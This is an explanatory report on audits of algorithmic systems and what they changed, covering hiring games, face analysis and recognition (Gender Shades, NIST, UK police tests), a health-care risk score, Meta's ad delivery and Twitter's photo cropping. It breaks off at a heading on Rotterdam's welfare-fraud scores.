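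### What the records cannot show

The most serious limit is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Nearly a thousand positions had too few applicants recorded as Black to test, so the 10.62% figure covers only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because their analysis was missing some affected positions and applicants. They are probably right about the totals, but for any single position, the missing answers about race could raise or lower the ratio, as the bounds for missing labels show. Black applicants who didn't disclose their race would usually have had to do far better than those who did to lift a very low ratio above 0.8. That seems unlikely, but the records are not complete enough to rule it out.

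The records also lack a measure of how well people would have done the job, so they can't show whether a gap has a legitimate explanation. The researchers did not know whether a less unequal model would have served the employers as well, which would matter in a disparate-impact case. They did not see the final hiring decisions either, though they think employers rarely considered people pymetrics had not recommended. The study covers one vendor whose product relies on games, so its percentages may not hold for software that reads résumés.

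### What a funded audit can leave out

The 2020 audit and the 2026 study can both be right. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics properly tested its models on a balanced set of past players before release. Bommasani and colleagues counted outcomes for the people who applied. Applicants for a particular job in a particular city can differ from a balanced set of players around the world, so a model that passes the pre-release test can still fail a test on real applicants.

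The company said it also re-tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. This safeguard was the most relevant to the later findings, but the contract excluded it from the audit. The auditors had also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine intersectional groups, and they did not assess whether the games predicted job performance. They disclosed all these exclusions, but an employer who heard only that pymetrics had "passed" an independent audit could easily have assumed that someone had checked the results for real applicants.

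The financial arrangements were more careful than the scope. The company paid a grant to the university, not to the auditors personally, before seeing the findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned, and kept the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They also published the contract and budget. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to a note, they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods and results.

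These terms are a reasonable model for other paid audits, because unpaid work would limit auditing to people who can afford it. However, they protect the auditor's answers but not the choice of questions. In a review of early audits of hiring systems, Brookings argued that auditing alone would not produce accountability and called for standards that regulators enforce.

The 2026 researchers were freer to choose their questions but still depended on the company's cooperation. Their agreement let pymetrics review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. They worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to provide access.

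### Passing the test and then changing the model

Even a well-designed audit covers only the model the auditor tested. A company could tune a model to pass and then restore a more profitable version. If it knows which cases the auditor used, it can keep the model's answers to those cases and change the rest.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves. They measure bias as the gap between two groups' selection rates. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, which means members of the favoured group whom the model refuses and members of the other group whom it approves. If the auditor checks B people and the larger group has s members, the company can always widen the gap by at least:

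(N − B) / s, or zero if B is larger than N

Suppose a tool has judged 1,000 men and 1,000 women and approved half of each. The company could widen the gap by approving the 500 refused men and refusing the 500 approved women, so N is 1,000. An auditor who guessed this plan would check only those 1,000 people. In a random sample, only about half of the people checked would be among them.

| People checked | Largest possible gap afterwards, best choice of people | Largest possible gap afterwards, random choice |
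|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 points | about 90 points |
| 600 | 40 points | about 70 points |
| 1,000 | none | about 50 points |

These are worst cases because they assume that the company can build a model that gives any pattern of answers, and few companies would want the widest possible gap. When the researchers tried the manipulation with two ordinary kinds of model, it achieved less than the theory allows. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it. Choosing cases near the model's cut-off, where a small change reverses the decision, worked better than choosing at random.

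The manipulation depends on knowing the audit cases, so the auditor should keep them private and use new ones each time. The company can also record a digital fingerprint of the model that passed, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would not reveal a new cut-off score or new instructions to a language model, so the company must log those too. The strongest check is for the auditor to return without notice after release and draw a random sample from the log of real decisions. This also catches a software update that unintentionally made the tool worse for one group.

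## Face analysis and face recognition: what audits changed

The three companies tested in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their gender classifiers within about six months of learning the results. Researchers then repeated the test, which gives unusually good evidence of what changed.

### Private notice, then publication

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw in someone else's software often tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, with the companies' names left out. A New York Times article made the names public on February 9, 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at a conference on February 24.

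IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, just before the conference. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. IBM also kept in touch with Buolamwini. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quoted IBM's description of "a very fruitful relationship" that informed its new database of a million faces. The database, Diversity in Faces, was made up of Flickr photographs and later drew lawsuits over biometric privacy.

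### The repeat audit

Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the parliamentary portraits through the new versions on August 21, 2018. They added two companies the first paper had not named: Amazon, whose Rekognition service police were using, and Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
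|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by more than 90%, and IBM's fell by about half. Overall error rates fell too, so no company improved by doing worse on everyone else. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women, about as high as those of the original three companies the year before.

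Microsoft's 1.5% error rate is about four women out of 270, so the true rate could be between 0.6% and 3.7%. The audit also left out faces that a product failed to detect. If a new version detects fewer of the difficult faces, its error rate can fall without any improvement in classification, so an auditor should also report failed detections for each group.

IBM reported that its new classifier had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on the company's own imitation of the test, compared with the researchers' figure of 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers that the classifier gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the researchers counted every answer.

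Leaving out low-confidence answers can greatly lower a classifier's reported error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 46 of 270 women wrong, and 70 of its answers, including 40 of the wrong ones, fall below the confidence cut-off. Counting only the remaining 200 answers cuts the error rate from 17% to 3% without any change to the software. A company that reports the lower figure should also say how many people in each group got no answer.

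### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

The audit probably affected what IBM and Microsoft did. Both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and both improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. The two companies missing from the first paper still had large gaps.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak, however, because nobody had tested their products in 2017. Those products might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. The comparison also includes only two companies, and the researchers chose each for a particular reason. Even the concentration of the gains among darker-skinned women is weaker evidence than it seems, since the error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero and could hardly fall further.

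The timing also doesn't show whether the companies responded to being named publicly or to being notified privately. IBM released its new version only two weeks after the New York Times article, so it had probably started work before it was named publicly. Buolamwini and Raji suggest that naming several competitors together put pressure on each of them. This is plausible, especially for Face++, which improved greatly despite engaging least with the researchers, but the study provides no way to test it.

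A stronger design would test products from a dozen companies, tell a randomly chosen half of the companies their results, and then test all the products again. Until the second test, the researchers would have to keep quiet about known faults in the other companies' products, which would be hard to defend if police were using those products.

The improvement may also have been narrower than the figures suggest. The companies did not have the portraits, but the published paper explained how to collect similar ones, so they could have tuned their products to official photographs of politicians. In testimony to Congress for *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) pointed out that the products still did worst on women of colour. Even a gap of a few points affects many people when a company applies its software to millions of faces. At Microsoft's new error rate, the software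 would make about 15,000 errors on a million darker-skinned women.

The repeat audit used the same portraits, so it could not show whether the products had improved for East Asian or nonbinary people, or at matching two photographs of the same person. The lack of evidence on matching became central to a dispute with Amazon.

### Classifying a face and recognising a person

Amazon objected the day after the repeat audit appeared. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, argued that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition had one feature that described faces, including their gender, and another that matched them. Police used the second to look for suspects, but the audit tested only the first. The think tank ITIF agreed, and its *Note to Press* (2019)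 called the two features as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

A gender classifier, which is a type of face analysis software, assigns a photograph to one of the categories its developers defined in advance. Face recognition software, which has no category for each person, converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares that list with one from another photograph to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. Comparing two photographs, as when someone unlocks a phone, is called one-to-one matching, and searching a database for one face is called one-to-many matching.

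In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the US government's study, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) made much the same complaint as Amazon. They noted that many people had cited *Gender Shades* and a related study as evidence against face recognition, although neither study had tested it.

Amazon's critics did not dispute that the two features differed. Twenty-six researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Amazon's former principal scientist Anima Anandkumar, published a letter defending the audit. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that bias in either feature was a reason to worry about the other, particularly when police were customers. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that Buolamwini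 added that police can use gender classification itself to narrow a search.

An auditor can't infer a face recognition system's false match rate from a gender classifier's errors, and has to test police searches to make claims about them. But it was reasonable to worry that recognition systems were biased too. A February 2019 study of 11 commercial recognition systems, which Buolamwini described to Congress, had already found that they were slower and less accurate for people with darker skin.

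### Amazon's threshold and its newer version

Amazon also objected that the researchers had ignored its confidence scores. It told police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence, and to treat those as one piece of evidence among several. Buolamwini replied that a wrong result can have a high confidence score, and that many customers keep the default settings.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a customer of Amazon's Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, the county's system showed officers the five closest faces however poor the resemblance, and Amazon had helped design it that way. Amazon's public advice on thresholds had also changed. One of its blog posts used a threshold of 85% in an example about finding persons of interest. After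 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Rekognition had matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, Amazon recommended at least 95%, and on the same day 99%.

The vendor's recommended threshold is worth testing, but the effect on the public depends on the threshold the customer uses. An auditor who can't find out what the customer uses should report results at several thresholds.

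Amazon's third objection was that the repeat audit had tested an old version of Rekognition, released before a major update in November 2018. The objection had some merit, since the audit could not show how Rekognition performed in January 2019. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, a question Amazon was best placed to answer.

Amazon said its own test of the update found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification across six ethnic groups. The test used 12,000 photographs, 1,000 of men and 1,000 of women from each group. That is enough to detect the difference between error rates of 1% and 3%, so the test could have been a serious answer to the criticism. But Amazon published neither the photographs nor the error rates in its reply. It also sorted people by ethnicity, which the 26 researchers considered a poor substitute for skin tone.

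The company also searched for politicians' photographs among a million other faces and reported no false matches at the 99% threshold. This result means little without the number of correct matches, because a threshold high enough to reject every pair of photographs would also produce no false matches.

### The US government's test in 2019

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Amazon was not among the developers, and Wood had said that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

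The test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government records: police mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at the border. The mugshots were labelled with the person's race. For the other sets, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

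False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had false match rates two to five times as high as men's, and the rates were also higher for children and old people. In NIST's searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots, African American women had more false positives than other groups.

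Rates of missed matches, in which the software fails to recognise two pictures of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. Simply calling face recognition "less accurate" for Black people is therefore misleading. A system applies the same threshold to everyone, so if an algorithm tends to give higher similarity scores to any two pictures of Black women, it will wrongly match more pairs of strangers but miss fewer true matches. The extra false matches harm innocent people whose faces resemble a suspect's.

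Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. NIST thought the training data might explain this but did not test it. Six developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted one-to-many algorithms whose false positive rates showed little or no detectable variation between groups, and some of these were also among the most accurate. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, and a buyer can choose a product without them.

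NIST acknowledged that its study tested prototype algorithms and did not include surveillance video or pictures from the web. But the large gaps in false matches appeared even with good portraits, so poor photography can't be the main cause.

### Why small error rates matter in a large database

Some readers of the 2019 report asked why anyone should care about a false match rate of one in 10,000. The answer is that a search compares one face with many. If FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of comparable people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is roughly:

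false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

NIST gives an example with invented rates in which men never match women.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a false alarm per search | 18% | 0.8% |
| False alarms in 1,000 searches | about 181 | about 8 |

Women make up a fifth of the database but account for most of the false alarms. The formula assumes that the software simply compares the face with every entry in turn. Some products adjust their scores to the contents of the database, so an auditor has to test them by running real searches.

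It also doesn't apply when police use a system like Washington County's, which always returns the five closest faces. If the person is not in the database, all five will be wrong, whatever that person's race. Grother and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the officer who looks at the pictures. No test of the software alone can show whether officers make more mistakes with some groups.

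### NIST's later figures

The gaps have not disappeared since 2019. In July 2022, NIST compared each algorithm's error rate for its worst-served group with the geometric mean of the rates for all groups, a kind of average suited to numbers that differ by large multiples. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the worst group's false match rate ranged from just over 6 times that average to more than 300 times. For missed matches, almost all the ratios were between 1 and 2.

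Corsight AI's publicity at the time shows how much an audit's result depends on which groups it compares. The vendor announced equal false match rates for Black and white men and women, but in NIST's table its worst group had a rate more than 20 times the average. Both can be true because NIST also compares people by age and by other regions of birth.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated on December 22, 2025, gives newer results for one-to-many searches. The test ran 858,098 photographs against a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. In one example, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms per search as Eastern European women, and West African women had 19 times as many. In a better example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

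The make-up of the database affects these ratios. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances of error. Dividing by the number of women in each group reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women, because the database contained only 10,675 of them.

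Age can widen the gap. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

NIST reports that some developers have reduced the differences in error rates between groups since 2019, though leading algorithms still generally make more errors on some groups than others. NIST's tests may have encouraged the wrong priority at first. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers who entered mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall, so NIST planned to report results in a way that rewarded equal false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's best and worst groups and the ratio between their error rates. NIST advises buyers to set the threshold according to the group with the most false alarms instead of relying on the vendor's average.

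### The companies that stopped selling to police

For more than a year after the repeat audit, the large American companies kept offering face recognition to police or defending its use. Microsoft had called for regulation in December 2018. Its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged the risk of biased outcomes but said that a ban on all government use would go too far. Amazon published guidelines and supported a national law.

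Cities acted sooner. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, and Oakland and Somerville also passed restrictions. Campaigners and politicians often cited *Gender Shades*. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling the technology to police mentioned the paper in a letter, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, mentioned it in letters to three federal agencies.

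In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year that same month, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft also said in June that it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

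All three announcements came within a few days of each other, about 17 months after the repeat audit and two and a half years after the first companies received notice. No new audit result explains that timing, so the protests were almost certainly the immediate cause. But the audits probably affected what the companies gave up. By 2020 there was published evidence of racial bias in face analysis and face recognition, and organised groups had been demanding this concession for two years. It is hard to say whether the companies would have made the same choice without that evidence.

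The audits' direct effect is clearer in the products. The companies reduced the error rates that the audits had measured. Microsoft went further in 2022 and began to withdraw the feature that estimated people's gender and age from their faces. An audit of accuracy does not settle whether police should search for people by face at all.

The withdrawals also did not affect much of the market, because specialist companies continued to supply police. They did not cover shops either. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after finding that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches.

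### What British tests found

British police use face recognition in two main ways. Live systems scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a still picture, perhaps from a security camera, with police photographs.

Buolamwini told Congress that South Wales Police had reported a false positive rate of 91% in early results from live face recognition. This means that 91% of the system's matches were wrong, not that it misidentified 91% of passers-by.

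A 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the live face recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras. With a watchlist of 10,000, it gave about one false alert for every 6,000 people who passed. If 60,000 people walk by and ten of them are on the watchlist, the police can expect about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. More than half of the alerts would be wrong, although very few passers-by would be wrongly flagged.

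The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alarms between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but Black people had significantly more false alarms at lower thresholds. A police force that lowers the threshold to catch more suspects therefore cannot rely on the result at 0.6.

The retrospective system did much worse. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's results for the algorithm used with the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from across the country. The table shows how often, at a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the test database returned a false match.

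| Group | False positive rate | False positives in 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and women accounted for most of the difference. As in the first *Gender Shades* results for Face++, an auditor who looked only at race would have missed that most of the errors affected women.

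Police leaders had known of the problem for more than a year. According to documents the Guardian reported in December 2025, the National Police Chiefs' Council first responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

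This is a practical example of the trade-off that NIST describes. The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the police lost, since some of the missing matches would have been wrong. To judge the decision, the public would need to know how many correct and false matches each group lost. An officer checks the results before anyone acts on them, which reduces the harm from a false match, but an innocent person has still become a possible suspect.

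### New software and the 2026 framework

The Home Office's longer-term response was to replace the software. On November 4, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a retrospective algorithm that independent testing had "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Forces can begin introducing it in 2027, more than a year after the old algorithm's error rates became public.

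Describing any face recognition product as "without bias" is too strong unless the claim specifies a threshold. The announcement does not name the algorithm. In October 2025 NPL had tested one from Idemia, whose one-to-many software also did well in NIST's 2019 test. NPL examined differences between groups in false positives at thresholds below 3052, and differences in correct identifications at thresholds above 3981. A police force that adopts such software needs to know which threshold it uses and what the test found at that threshold.

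The government announced a new legal framework on the same day. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) followed a consultation that ran from December 4, 2025 to February 12, 2026. The government intends to pass a law setting out when police and other public bodies may use face recognition and similar technologies. An independent watchdog would take over the work of several existing bodies and check that forces comply. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

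The plans also include rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a code of practice for police, and a separate code for businesses such as shops. These are still plans, but the government has already paid to triple the number of vans with live face recognition. To support the policy, the Home Office cited 173 arrests from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The arrests are some evidence that the system is useful, but they don't show how its errors were distributed by age, gender or race.

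The announcement does not specify how large a difference between groups would make a product fail the test, or whether a force would need a new test after changing its threshold. The second question matters more after 2024, when the police reduced the bias by changing the threshold and then brought it back by reversing the change.

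## Health care, advertising, photo cropping and welfare: what audits changed

Companies could respond to *Gender Shades* by training a more accurate classifier, but other audits have found problems that more accurate predictions would not solve. A health-care vendor tested a different target for its predictions, and Facebook began adjusting who sees housing advertisements. Twitter stopped cropping most photos in its phone apps. Rotterdam and Amsterdam stopped using software to score people for welfare fraud.

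### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find patients for care management programs, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms, which turned a year of each patient's insurance claims into a risk score. Scores in the top 3% qualified a patient automatically, and scores above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the program.

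The researchers worked with a large hospital that used the algorithm and held both the scores and the medical records, so they did not have to ask the vendor for data. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 white patients. Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

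The gap arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to appointments and distrust of doctors. An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs would have found little wrong, because among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

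The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Hospitals should not expect a new algorithm to achieve the second figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained three real predictors on the hospital's data, and these give a better idea of what is possible.

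| Target of the predictor | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm flagged. The flagged group also accounted for more of the illness but included fewer of the most expensive patients.

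Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. An organisation that relies on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's bias should therefore measure whether they catch it.

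The researchers contacted the vendor only after finishing their analysis. The vendor repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then tested a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

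They began an unpaid collaboration to put an improved version into a future release. The paper does not report that hospitals received that version. The 84% figure comes from past records, so it does not show that any additional Black patient got a nurse. Checking that would require repeating the comparison at a hospital that had installed the new version.

### Who sees a Facebook advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, but they can usually afford to reach only part of it, and Facebook's algorithms decide which members of that audience see the advertisement. Early criticism focused on the advertisers' choices, after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Even if Facebook restricted those options, its algorithms could still deliver advertisements in a biased way.

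Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested delivery separately. In this kind of paired test, the auditor buys two advertisements, perhaps for different jobs, with the same audience, budget and dates. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the auditor's targeting can't be the reason. The researchers found skewed delivery even when they targeted a broad audience, and both the advertisement's content and its budget contributed. Content matters because Facebook predicts which users will find an advertisement relevant. Budget can matter because some users are more expensive to reach. If many advertisers compete for women's attention, for example, a small budget will buy more views from men.

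Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad. Auditors therefore use voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They upload an audience in which Black and white voters live in different areas, then infer each viewer's race from the location of the view.

Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, but a later audit found that bias persisted in its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, by then called Meta, under the Fair Housing Act, and settled the same day. This was the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements and to build a system to reduce racial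 and gender differences in their delivery. It also paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*

### How Meta's variance reduction system works

The new system compares two sets of percentages for each advertisement. A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertising that people in the target audience saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the views of this particular advertisement. Then:

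variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women have an eligible share of 50% but account for 62% of the views, the variance is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12%. About 12% of the views would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

Advertisements compete in an automated auction each time a user could see one, and Meta usually sets the bids on the advertisers' behalf. When a group sees too little of a housing advertisement, Meta's system adjusts the bids to win more auctions for users likely to be in that group. The system uses overall measurements of variance and does not receive any individual's race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes.

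In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets for housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of these advertisements for gender and in 81% for estimated race. The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance and had issued five reports by the end of 2024. But Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the totals that Guidehouse uses to recalculate the results. Guidehouse runs no test advertisements, so it can find mistakes in Meta's arithmetic more easily than mistakes in its counts.

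### An independent test of the remedy

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test of Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. They needed to run the same advertisement with the system on and off. Advertisers must declare real housing advertisements, and doing so turns the system on, so they used six other advertisements, including ones for a hair product, golf and two universities. They ran each as a pair of identical copies and falsely labelled one copy as housing. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure gender and half to measure race, and spent $20 on each copy.

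Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender variance changed less because it was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs that measured gender.

These results assume that the system did not consistently miss its target in one direction. Meta does not disclose eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average results of the copies with the system on, a method that would not detect such a miss. The hair advertisement provides more direct evidence. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of its views without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

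The improvement had drawbacks for advertisers and users, because the copies with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it, which would be a poor outcome for an advertisement for an affordable flat. The extra expense is avoidable, since the researchers also tried dividing the budget between groups in advance, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

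The researchers also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The targets are based on views rather than people. An advertisement seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by a single woman would have a perfect score if the eligible shares were equal. The targets also give a small advertisement the same weight as a huge one. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this.

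The Justice Department said court oversight was due to run through June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no extension. Unless the parties agreed to one later, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or submit to reviews, though the Fair Housing Act still applies. Outside auditors can repeat the paired test with an ordinary advertising account, which would be especially useful now.

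### Twitter's photo crops

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photos for its users' timelines. The model had learned from records of people's eye movements to predict where people would look in a picture. It scored points across the image, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020 users noticed that the crops seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* described two examples. The preview of a picture of a Zoom call apparently showed a white user instead of his Black colleague, and the preview of a picture with Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell showed McConnell. Such examples can prompt an audit but cannot replace one, because users are more likely to share a crop that looks biased.

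Twitter had already audited its cropping model before launch, but the audit changed nothing. The company joined pairs of faces from different groups into single images and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that Twitter ran 200 trials for each pair of groups and found no racial or gender bias. A test of 200 trials has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the model chose white faces 54% of the time, the test would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the bias.

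For the second audit, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), three Twitter employees used 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison. The photographs and the labels for gender and ethnicity came from Wikidata, a public database. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the main results as differences of 8%, 4%, 7% and 2% from parity. The gap between the groups is twice the reported figure, since a difference of 8% from parity means that the algorithm favored one group 58% of the time and the other 42%.

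| Comparison | Group favoured | Times favoured group won | Times other group won | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.57 |

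The audit's margin of error of one percentage point accounts only for the random pairing of photographs. The set had 213 white women, so each appeared about 47 times in 10,000 pairs. A different set of celebrities could have changed the results by more than one percentage point.

The model's preference also depended on the rest of the picture. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing them, the model favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women shrank. It still favoured women over men. The model may have favoured white people in the original test because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Consistent with this, a Twitter user who tested faces on plain white backgrounds found that the model favoured Black people. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would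 not excuse the result.

Small differences in scores had large effects because the software always used the highest-scoring point. If two faces in a photo scored 0.51 and 0.50, every viewer would see the first. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores would have shown each face about half the time.

Users had also complained that the model cropped to women's bodies. The researchers checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women and found that about three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. A sample of 100 can rule out a common problem, but not one that affects 1% of women's photographs.

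Yee and colleagues recommended ending automatic cropping. Even if it had favored each group at equal rates, software would still have decided whom a picture was about, and they thought the person posting it should decide. Twitter began testing uncropped photos in March 2021, and by May it was showing photos of standard proportions in full to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps. Anyone could check this change by posting a photo, so it needed no statistical follow-up.

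Twitter also published its code, so outsiders could examine the old model. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* noted that the company's paper listed three public datasets as the training data, while an earlier Twitter blog post mentioned additional data from third parties. Outsiders who had the code therefore still could not be sure what data the model was trained on.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud scores

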